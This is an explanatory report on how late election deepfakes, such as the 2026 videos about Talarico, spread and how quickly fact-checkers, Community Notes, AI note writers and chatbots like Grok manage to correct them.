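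A correction was available fairly soon. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported on 23 October that the real former student had denied the accusation and called the videos fake. Using a real person's identity makes a false witness more convincing, because anyone who looks up the name will find that the person exists, but it also lets reporters contact that person. A cruder video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, also used real people's identities. It imitated a newscast and showed pictures of his former staff, one of whom, Haya Akbik, told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

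People who voted on 3 November had a long window for correction, two weeks, but YAC News points out that the videos appeared a day after early voting opened in Texas. Somebody who saw one on Wednesday morning and voted at lunchtime had only a few hours, and voted before X suspended the accounts and two days before the student's denial appeared in that report. The release date gave the operation time to build an audience while some of that audience was already voting. It also fits the expectation that a deceiver without a broadcaster's reach must release earlier than one who has it.

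The view count overstates how many voters saw the video. X can count the same person more than once, and many viewers must have lived outside Texas. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites an NBC News report of more than 1.3 million views for one post about Talarico. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation of another Russian bot network, Matryoshka, whose posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg concluded that fake engagement had inflated the numbers. There is no similar finding about the Talarico videos, and their spread through large accounts looks more like real attention, but the view count alone can't confirm that.

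Even if all 857,000 views came from different Texans who had not yet voted, the video would have changed about 1,100 votes, assuming it had the average effect of ordinary campaign contact. A fabricated assault accusation could have a much larger effect on someone who believed it, or none on someone who already disliked Talarico. Linvill thinks such operations rarely persuade anyone and mostly reinforce existing beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, told NPR that posts late in a campaign are meant to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. If she is right, a survey of which candidate people prefer would miss most of the effect.

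Researchers expected more fakes about voting and ballot processing around election day. On 2 November, the day before the vote, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported faked claims against three Democratic candidates. The Associated Press had named two five days earlier. No fake from the last three days seems to have become as widely known as the Talarico videos.

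These operations also work earlier in campaigns. Meduza dates the first warnings about Matryoshka's midterm videos to early September. In the videos, cloned celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. NPR reports that the same Russian operations also targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere in 2026, and Linvill counted half a dozen European countries in six months. An operation that publishes all year will have something circulating in the last week of almost any campaign, whether or not anyone timed it for that week.

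| Fake | Time from release to close of polls | First public answer | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron leaks, 2017 | About 47 hours | About 3 hours | 47,000 tweets in 3.5 hours |
| Šimečka recording, 2023 | About 2 days | Quick denials | Unknown, partly in private messages |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | About 48 hours | Within a day | 5,000 to 25,000 calls |
| Bucks County video, 2024 | About 290 hours (12 days) | Within hours | Hundreds of thousands of views |
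| Connolly bulletin, 2025 | About 3 days | By the next day | Tens of thousands on Facebook |
| Talarico videos, 2026 | About 340 hours (14 days) | Suspensions the next day, student's denial reported within 3 days | 857,000 views of one video in 24 hours |

### Why one election cannot show an effect

In every case in the table, somebody publicly answered the fake before the polls closed. This may partly reflect which cases become famous. A fake that nobody exposes doesn't enter a list of fakes, and one exposed a month after a local election may never make the national news, so the table can't show how often corrections come in time.

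We also can't tell from these cases how many votes the fakes changed. To measure the effect of the Slovak recording, a researcher would need to know how the people who heard it would have voted otherwise. Gerber and colleagues could estimate the effect of television advertisements in Texas because they had chosen at random where and when the advertisements ran. Forgers don't spread fakes at random, and the people who encounter a fake differ from those who don't. Listeners in pro-Fico channels, for example, would have voted for Fico more often than other Slovaks even without the recording.

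Comparing polls from before and after a fake's release doesn't show how much the fake changed opinion. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four percentage points just because of who happened to be interviewed. To reliably detect a real change of one point, a pollster would need to interview about 39,000 people before the fake and another 39,000 within a day or two after it. Even then, the pollster couldn't separate the effect of the fake from that of a debate or a bad headline on the same day.

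Polls can also be wrong in ways that a larger sample doesn't fix. The last French polls before the Macron leaks gave Macron about 62% of the vote, and he won 66%. If the leak caused that difference, it gained him four points, which almost nobody believes. The claim about Slovakia rests on the same kind of comparison between polls and results.

Nearly 13% of voters spoiled their ballots in the Irish election, a record. For weeks before the video of Connolly's false withdrawal appeared, an organised campaign had been urging people to do this in protest at the narrow choice of candidates. Someone unaware of that campaign could easily mistake the spoiled ballots for a sign that the video had confused Connolly's supporters.

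A target's victory also doesn't prove that a fake had no effect. Connolly beat her nearest rival by about 34 points. If the video had taken two points from her, she would still have won by a landslide, and nobody would have noticed the loss. The same two points would decide a close race. Deceivers also have good reason to attack front-runners, who usually win anyway, so many targets of late fakes will win even if the fakes do some damage. A clumsy fake may even help its target by winning sympathy.

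Some harms don't depend on the election result. The video attached Akbik's name and photograph to an accusation she never made, and she said it damaged both her reputation and Brown's. Farid told Michigan Public that he did not think the deepfakes of 2024 had changed the outcome of the US election, but that he did think they had affected people's thinking. This is an informed judgement, and nobody has measured either effect.

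### How common deceptive election deepfakes are

Counting deepfakes avoids relying on a few famous cases. In a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that *Wired* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024, and found no intention to deceive in 39. Of those, the most common kind, with 19 cases, was campaign material, such as a speech translated into a language the candidate doesn't speak. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

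Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the content in the 39 deceptive cases would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice impersonator. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

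Their explanation is that a deceiver's main difficulty is finding an audience, which AI does little to provide. They argue that people accept even crude false stories that fit what they already believe, and that additional stories only compete for the same attention. The Texas case partly supports them, since the videos reached their large audience through influential accounts. But Storm-1516 typically uses AI to replace an actor's face with somebody else's. An unaltered actor can play an anonymous witness, but would struggle to pass for a named person whose photographs anyone can look up. Hiring an actor for a few hundred dollars, without using AI, may therefore not have produced the same deception.

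Later and larger counts give a similar picture of 2024. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. India and the United States had the most, with 30 each. Foreign actors were behind 20% of the incidents, and nobody could identify the original source of 46%. Meta reported that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms.

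CIVICUS describes the 215 incidents as disinformation but also reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, so the number of deceptive fakes must be lower. Including the incidents that researchers missed would raise the number. Countries with little press coverage or internet access had few recorded incidents, and a clip that circulates only in private chats may never reach a database. Zeve Sanderson, a researcher at New York University, told Michigan Public that there was still no rigorous account of who had used generative AI at scale in 2024, or for what.

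A count also gives the same weight to a parody seen by a hundred people and a forged confession heard by a million on the eve of a vote. The low numbers are good evidence that the flood of deepfakes many people predicted for 2024 didn't happen. They are weaker evidence about late fakes, because a single one could matter in a close election. The tools have also improved since then, and CIVICUS found no comprehensive data for 2025.

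### Open AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI was far more visible in the 2026 midterms, mainly because campaigns used it openly in advertisements. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted at least 164 political advertisements made or altered with AI by 4 September. Six weeks later, the project's count had reached 220 advertisements and $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such advertisements then. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the AI advertisements.

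Many of these advertisements could hardly have deceived anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes advertisements that showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator. Others were more plausible. In March, according to PolitiFact, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico read out X posts that the real Talarico had written but had never read aloud on camera. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them.

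An advertisement that doesn't disclose its use of AI can mislead people, but a covert late fake is harder to correct in time. Voters and reporters know who published the committee's advertisement, the committee can be held responsible for it, and Talarico had about seven months to answer it. The October videos came from a new account that concealed the sender's identity, and they accused him of an invented crime while people were already voting.

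The advertising totals are therefore almost no help in measuring covert fakes. Storm-1516's videos would add nothing to the $187 million, however many Texas voters saw them. Before the election, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told reporters that foreign governments were running a "pretty robust" effort to influence voters but that nothing suggested they could or would interfere with the voting itself. His assurance concerned only the security of the voting, so it doesn't show how many voters believed what they saw.

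## How fast false claims spread and how long checking takes

Users of X can attach corrections to other people's posts through Community Notes. A typical correction appears 15 to 18 hours after the post, by which time most of the sharing is over. Older measurements of fact-checking on X, then called Twitter, show similar delays. How much a correction can help depends on how long the post keeps reaching new readers, which may be an hour or several days.

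### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known study of how fast false claims spread is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It traced on Twitter, from 2006 to 2017, rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The data comprised about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and its chain of retweets. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true cascades rarely reached more than 1,000.

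The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true ones, so well-connected accounts don't explain the difference. After controlling for such characteristics, a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty is part of the reason. False rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and people's replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories equally.

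The sixfold difference is between false rumours and separate rumours that turned out to be true, so it doesn't measure a lie's head start over its correction. The sample also contains only stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate, and they have little reason to investigate a true story that nobody doubts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) note in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that a later analysis of the same data found no difference in shape between true and false cascades of equal size, so although false stories spread further, they apparently spread in much the same way as true ones.

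### The lag between a claim and its correction

In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) measured how far the sharing of fact-checks lagged behind the sharing of false stories on Twitter. For about three months from October 2015, they collected 1.29 million tweets that linked to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 that linked to six fact-checking sites. The two records of activity matched best with a delay of 13 hours, and the researchers put the typical lag at 10 to 20 hours. The method compares total volumes, so it doesn't pair each false story with its own correction.

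In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga and colleagues measured how long rumours took to resolve. Journalists reviewed tweets about nine news events, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris, and marked the tweet that settled whether each rumour was true. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve, and the median false one took over 14. One likely reason is that a single witness or official can confirm a true report, while refuting a false one may mean ruling out several ways it could have happened.

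Even 14 hours is probably an underestimate. Of the 330 rumours in the study, 103 never received a verdict, and the journalists couldn't find a tweet that resolved another 98. The medians therefore cover only the 129 rumours for which the journalists could find a resolving tweet from the data collection period.

### How many readers are left after 15 hours

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured how quickly tweets get their views. In January 2023, soon after Twitter began publishing view counts, they recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over 11 hours, and again after 24 hours. The median tweet received half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets took much longer. In a larger sample, views came fastest 72 seconds after posting.

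Suppose that the rate of new views halves every 80 minutes. If a correction appears *t* minutes after the post, the share of the eventual audience that has already seen the post is

1 − 2^(−*t*/80)

About 40% of the audience has seen the claim after one hour, 88% after four hours and over 99.9% after 15 hours. Saving an hour therefore helps more when the correction comes early. A checker who takes one hour instead of two raises the share of the audience that has yet to see the claim from 35% to 59%, while one who takes 14 hours instead of 15 gains almost nothing.

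However, the formula describes an ordinary post, and few ordinary posts need correcting. The median tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' larger sample had seven views after half an hour. Even in this sample, about a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first day and the third, when the formula predicts almost no new views.

Posts that attract fact-checkers tend to spread for longer. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts, from a large study of posts that users had tried to correct. If reposting slowed steadily at that rate, about 81% of reposts would come before a correction at 15 hours. This is close to the estimate in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has occurred.

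Claims that spread slowly at first give checkers more time. Both half-lives are measured from posting, but a claim from an unknown account may get little attention for hours before somebody influential shares it, as happened for about 12 hours with the false videos about James Talarico. Suppose a post has almost no audience for 12 hours, then gets a surge of views, with new views halving every 80 minutes. A correction 15 hours after posting comes only three hours into the surge, when 21% of the audience has yet to see the post. A correction after 11 hours would come before almost anyone had seen it. But most posts without an audience never get one, so checkers can't easily tell which of them to prepare for.

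A claim can also keep appearing on other networks after a note about it has been published. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival to X, for 340 written claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of them, in 916 posts. For 48% of those posts, a note about the same claim had already been published on X when the post appeared, so somebody who recognised the match could have corrected the post immediately. The researchers left out claims that depended on images or video, so their figures don't cover deepfakes. However, X already copies some notes to other posts that contain the same picture or clip.

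### What slows each step of a check

Before readers see a correction, somebody has to notice the claim, decide to check it, find its source, examine any recording or image, write up the result, publish it and attach it to the post. The studies of this delay measure only its total length, so they can't show which step takes longest.

A large audience doesn't guarantee early scrutiny. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recorded when commenters in two Reddit forums about AI agents first asked for evidence or offered some. Among the threads where this happened, it happened within an hour in 27% of the most popular threads and 72% of the others in one forum. This is weak evidence about false claims, because the researchers didn't assess whether the threads were accurate, and a thread needed a score of only six to count as popular. An early request for evidence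 may also stop a thread from becoming popular.

Fact-checkers can't investigate every claim they notice. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) says that the British charity Full Fact chooses claims by considering, among other things, whether they could harm people, whether they concern a matter of public debate, and how widely people have shared them. Using reach saves effort, but it can mean that a claim qualifies for checking only after many people have seen it.

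When a forger has altered a real video, the checker can often find the original and compare the two, but an invented event has no original. In 60 of 112 checks that involved confirmed or suspected AI, Full Fact's evidence included the fact that no credible source had reported what the claim described. For example, one fake picture suggested that Iran had shot down a satellite, but private companies and governments would probably have detected the debris. A lack of reports is only convincing once those sources have had time to report. Another 32 checks relied on a statement from the subject of the claim or another interested party, who had to be willing to answer.

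AI has made forensic analysis a more common part of fact-checking. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The most common evidence of AI was a visible or audible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands, but such mistakes are becoming rarer. Watermarks gave the strongest evidence and appeared in 36 of the 112 cases, including 13 where only Google's SynthID detector could find them. In just 33 cases, Full Fact stated without qualification that AI was involved.

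Audio is the hardest format to check. In 21 cases, the suspected AI was only in the soundtrack of a video. Experts often can't reach a firm conclusion about a recording that consists only of sound, and a skilled human impersonator could have made it. Checkers can sometimes test the claim instead of the voice. Many of the recordings imitated Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing new charges or fines, and the government's actual policy shows that such an announcement is false whoever spoke the words. Checkers can't use this method on a recording of a supposed private conversation, like the one released before the Slovak election.

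When writing up a check, the fact-checker has to state how certain the evidence is. In most of Full Fact's AI cases, this meant choosing between words such as "likely" and "possible". If an investigation is inconclusive, Full Fact may publish nothing, so the time spent on it produces no correction. Publishing is quick, but the correction may reach few of the people who need it. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study in which over half of US adults had never visited a fact-checking site.

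**Attaching.** Only the platform can put a notice on the post itself. On X, this step depends on a vote among users.

### How Community Notes decides when a note appears

Any enrolled contributor can propose a short note on a post, and other contributors then rate whether it is helpful. The public can't see the note until an algorithm classifies it as helpful. The algorithm requires agreement between contributors who usually disagree, so a simple majority isn't enough.

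X publishes the algorithm. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

*m* + *g* + *h* + *p* × *q*

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, and *h* is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term accounts for raters taking sides. In it, *p* is the rater's position on a scale that the algorithm works out from past ratings, and *q* is how much the note appeals to one end of that scale. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X shows a note when its *h* is high enough.

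In an invented example that ignores *m* and *g*, one camp of raters sits at −1 on the scale and the other at +1. In the first camp, 90% rate note A helpful, compared with 10% in the second, while 70% of each camp rate note B helpful. The best fit gives note A an *h* of 0.5 and a strong slant towards the first camp, and gives note B an *h* of 0.7 and no slant. If nine in ten raters belonged to the first camp, a simple vote would favour note A by 82% to 70%, but the algorithm would still rank note B higher.

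Identifying a helpful note takes time because early ratings may come mostly from one camp, and the algorithm can't distinguish a generally helpful note from a partisan one until the other camp has rated it too. Suppose a note gets a rating every 10 minutes, and one rater in ten belongs to the smaller camp. The first five ratings would take 50 minutes to collect, but five from the smaller camp would take more than eight hours on average.

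In return, the rule makes it harder for one side to push through misleading notes, and the notes that appear seem reliable. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

### How long notes take

de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note. Their study, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that researches disinformation and extremism, covered English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours from the same large study as the repost half-life. These delays are slightly longer than the 13 and 14 hours that researchers measured a decade ago, but the studies start and stop the clock at different events, so they can't show whether checking has become slower.

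The medians also leave out notes that X never displayed. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed only 10.1% of the notes that contributors wrote between October 2022 and June 2024. Many of the others were presumably poor or duplicated another note on the same post. But de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and up to X's standards. X had published two. The misleading posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 US election was stolen.

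Coverage was also poor during emergencies. For Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 false or harmful posts with more than 111 million views combined. Only five of the posts (10%) had a visible note, and the median delay for those was 46 hours. With so few posts, that delay is only a rough guide and is less certain than the finding of low coverage.

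Half of the hurricane posts without a visible note had at least one proposed note that hadn't received enough helpful ratings, so more raters might have helped. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the main shortage was of people to write notes. Just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a note, and fewer than 15% of the rest had even a proposed one.

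A published note can also disappear. One influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on a post that called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event". Within an hour, ratings of "unhelpful" surged and the note disappeared.

### How much difference faster notes make

To estimate how notes affect a post's spread, Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted mix of posts that had a proposed note but never a visible one. The mix matched the post's views, likes and reposts over time until the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%, but reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6%, because most reposts happened before the note appeared.

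Dividing the second reduction by the first gives the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared. The last column of this table gives that share for faster and slower notes.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
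| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The same calculation for views suggests that about 41% were still to come when notes appeared, since notes reduced later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%. Half of the notes took longer than 23 hours, and with the 80-minute half-life almost no views would have remained by then. The posts in this study averaged nearly 3 million views, and people evidently keep viewing posts of that size for days. A correction after 15 hours is therefore still useful for the most popular false posts, although it comes too late for most of the people who repost them.

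Chuai and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a larger dataset of 237,677 posts, which users had reposted more than 431 million times. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The reduction was 68.0% for notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post and 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

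In both studies, an early note has more reposts left to prevent and prevents a larger share of them. Some of this difference may come from the posts themselves, since a blatant fake probably gets a note sooner than a subtle one, and readers may also be quicker to stop sharing it. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the pattern doesn't prove that speed causes the larger effect. If speed does cause it, the total reduction in reposts would have roughly doubled had every note worked as well as those in the fastest quarter.

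Very late notes may attract attention. When a note took more than 47 hours, later views were 13.6% higher and replies 27.0% higher than they would otherwise have been, though likes and reposts still fell.

An effect on individual posts doesn't guarantee a visible effect on the whole platform. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared retweets and likes before and after Community Notes became public, and found no evidence that engagement with misleading posts fell. They think the notes came too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. Their data end in April 2023, before X shortened the time it takes to run the algorithm and display a note.

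### When claims arrive faster than people can check them

Each claim also has to wait its turn. Imagine a fact-checking desk that works around the clock and can check 10 claims a day on average. Claims arrive at random, the time each one needs varies, and the desk takes them in order. With *a* arrivals a day, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a claim's arrival to its completed check as

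1/(10 − *a*) days

When 8 claims arrive a day, the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its check is half a day. With 9 arrivals it is one day, and with 9.5 it is two days. Checking each claim takes only a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. Above 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit.

A few additional claims can therefore make a desk that is nearly at capacity miss a deadline. In the invented city, the newspaper published its correction 13 hours before the polls closed. If its reporters worked as this desk does, an increase from 8 claims a day to 9 would delay the correction by 12 hours. An increase to 9.5 would delay it until almost a day after the vote. The additional claims would cause these delays even if they were unconvincing or unrelated to the election.

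Community Notes similarly depends on its raters. AI programs can now submit notes too, which adds notes but not raters. Arora and colleagues argue that this makes rating, rather than writing, the main bottleneck, because contributors still have to judge whether each proposed note is accurate, relevant and useful.

Checkers practise triage, dealing first with the claims that could do the most harm. Suppose 12 claims arrive each day, two of them serious, at a desk that can check 10 a day and sets other work aside when a serious claim comes in. The average time for a serious claim is then 1/(10 − 2) days, or three hours, although the desk as a whole is overloaded. The other claims wait, and many are never checked.

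Triage only works if somebody can recognise a serious claim before checking it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of Full Fact's 112 AI-related items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, but in only 19 of these was the reason that the topic was trivial, which an editor could see immediately. In 17 the claim was only slightly inaccurate, and in 24 too few people believed it. Establishing either of those takes some research.

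View counts are also a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the items with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, but the claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

### Operation Overload

One campaign sends false claims directly to the people who check them. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech described it in a June 2024 report and called it Operation Overload. Pro-Russian operators had contacted more than 800 fact-checkers, newsrooms and researchers, by email and on X, asking them to verify stories the campaign had fabricated. Other researchers call the operation Matryoshka, which is also the name of the network that published videos of cloned celebrities before the 2026 US midterms.

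The requests exploit the weakness in triage. Worried readers are a normal source of tips about false claims, so somebody in the newsroom has to look at each message before deciding that it can wait. The campaign can also gain from a successful check, because an article debunking an obscure fake introduces it to a new audience. If hardly anyone except fact-checkers has seen a fake, the best response may be to publish nothing.

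AI makes the decoys easier to produce. CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 separate pieces of content from the campaign in the year to June 2024, and 587 in the next period they counted, about eight months to May 2025. The operators had made most of the 587 with AI tools. But operators who repeat themselves are easier to recognise. In 47 of Full Fact's 112 cases, the evidence included a resemblance to something fact-checkers had already debunked. The counts of emails and videos don't show how many hours checkers lost to them, so nobody knows how much the campaign has delayed other corrections.

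## Using AI to check claims faster

AI can draft a correction in seconds, but it has sped up the rest of fact-checking much less than it has sped up forgery. Unlike a forger, who can make up a scandal, a checker needs evidence and, on X, the agreement of human raters.

### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes. Each program receives posts that users have questioned by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. The program searches for evidence, drafts a short note with links and submits it. Human contributors then rate the note like any other.

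*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X controls the programs. A new program must first submit 50 trial notes, and X checks that they have working links, aren't abusive and address the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, the program's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

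Miller and colleagues work for X's owner, SpaceXAI, and run the most productive program, Community Writer. It monitors the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those unlikely to succeed, which saves raters' time. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, but used only 22% of the ratings. AI notes also extend coverage. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, and X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

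The gain in speed is smaller, because a program can't start until a post reaches it. In the largest of X's four feeds, the median post was already about three hours old. Other AI writers took most of their posts from the smallest feed, where the median age was ten hours. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of the seven months to March 2026, found that rating then took a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. For one note in ten, it took about 45 hours.

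A post takes three hours to reach a program and its note takes six to be rated, for a total of nine hours, compared with the median of 15.6 hours in the year to March 2025. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, about 37% of reposts are still to come after nine hours, compared with 18% after 15.6. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different months and sets of posts. It suggests that AI writers could double the share of reposts a note can affect, but that even faster drafting would add almost nothing.

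Two studies comparing the quality of AI and human notes appear to conflict. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months, and X displayed 13% of its notes and 18% of the human notes on the same posts. Timing explains much of that gap. Where a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first, and later notes get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. R Street compared notes on different posts, which probably raises the AI writers' rate because they see only posts that users have already questioned.

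The most common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. R Street found this reason in about half of the "not helpful" ratings, and some of the notes had fact-checked jokes. Li and Bakker's program had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content, which is a more serious weakness when a fake appears late. The program had no reverse image search or watermark detector.

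Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A systematic error in one of these programs can affect notes on hundreds of posts, and only the raters can stop it.

### Asking a chatbot "is this true?"

A chatbot can answer without waiting for ratings. On X, a user can reply to a post and tag Grok, which typically answers in public within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

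Grok's answers to users on X cover far more posts than Community Notes does. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% of them displayed a note. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X doesn't display notes that do so. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% true. A quick confirmation could help when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake. But Grok's answers appear among the replies, where few people may see them, and only 30% named a source or gave a link.

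In 2025, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. The rates were 57.9% and 59.3% in a test of 188 posts by Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite. Newer models may do better.

Breaking news is harder, because the chatbot may find little reliable reporting to draw on. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. A few months later, Grok wrongly dated new footage of a protest to 2017. According to the fact-checking site That's Nonsense, Grok gave the right year two days later, which would be too late for many deadlines.

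Chatbots did well in a newer test of claims about recent events. After Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that when the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR published the results at the end of August, so reporters may have had weeks to establish the facts before the test. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how chatbots handle a claim in the first hours after it appears.

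A chatbot can reject a false claim and still get details wrong. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. These errors matter because people tend to trust chatbots' answers. In experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that participants changed their judgements of headlines even when the chatbot's check was wrong or inconclusive.

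### The Brennan Center tests

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots on both written claims and AI-made media between February and August 2026. The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, using the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they did make some mistakes. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

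The researchers then asked AI tools to make fake election material, and every tool produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves.

Follow-up tests in autumn 2026 found little improvement. The chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the image-making test on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one of the companies that make them. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to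 make in April.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, found the same weakness when they tested three chatbots on videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-made in 78% to 95% of the tests, depending on the chatbot.

The difference between written claims and images probably comes from what others have already published. Election officials, courts and journalists have spent years refuting stories about rigged machines, and a chatbot can draw on their work. Nobody has yet written about an image made this morning, so the chatbot has to judge the image itself.

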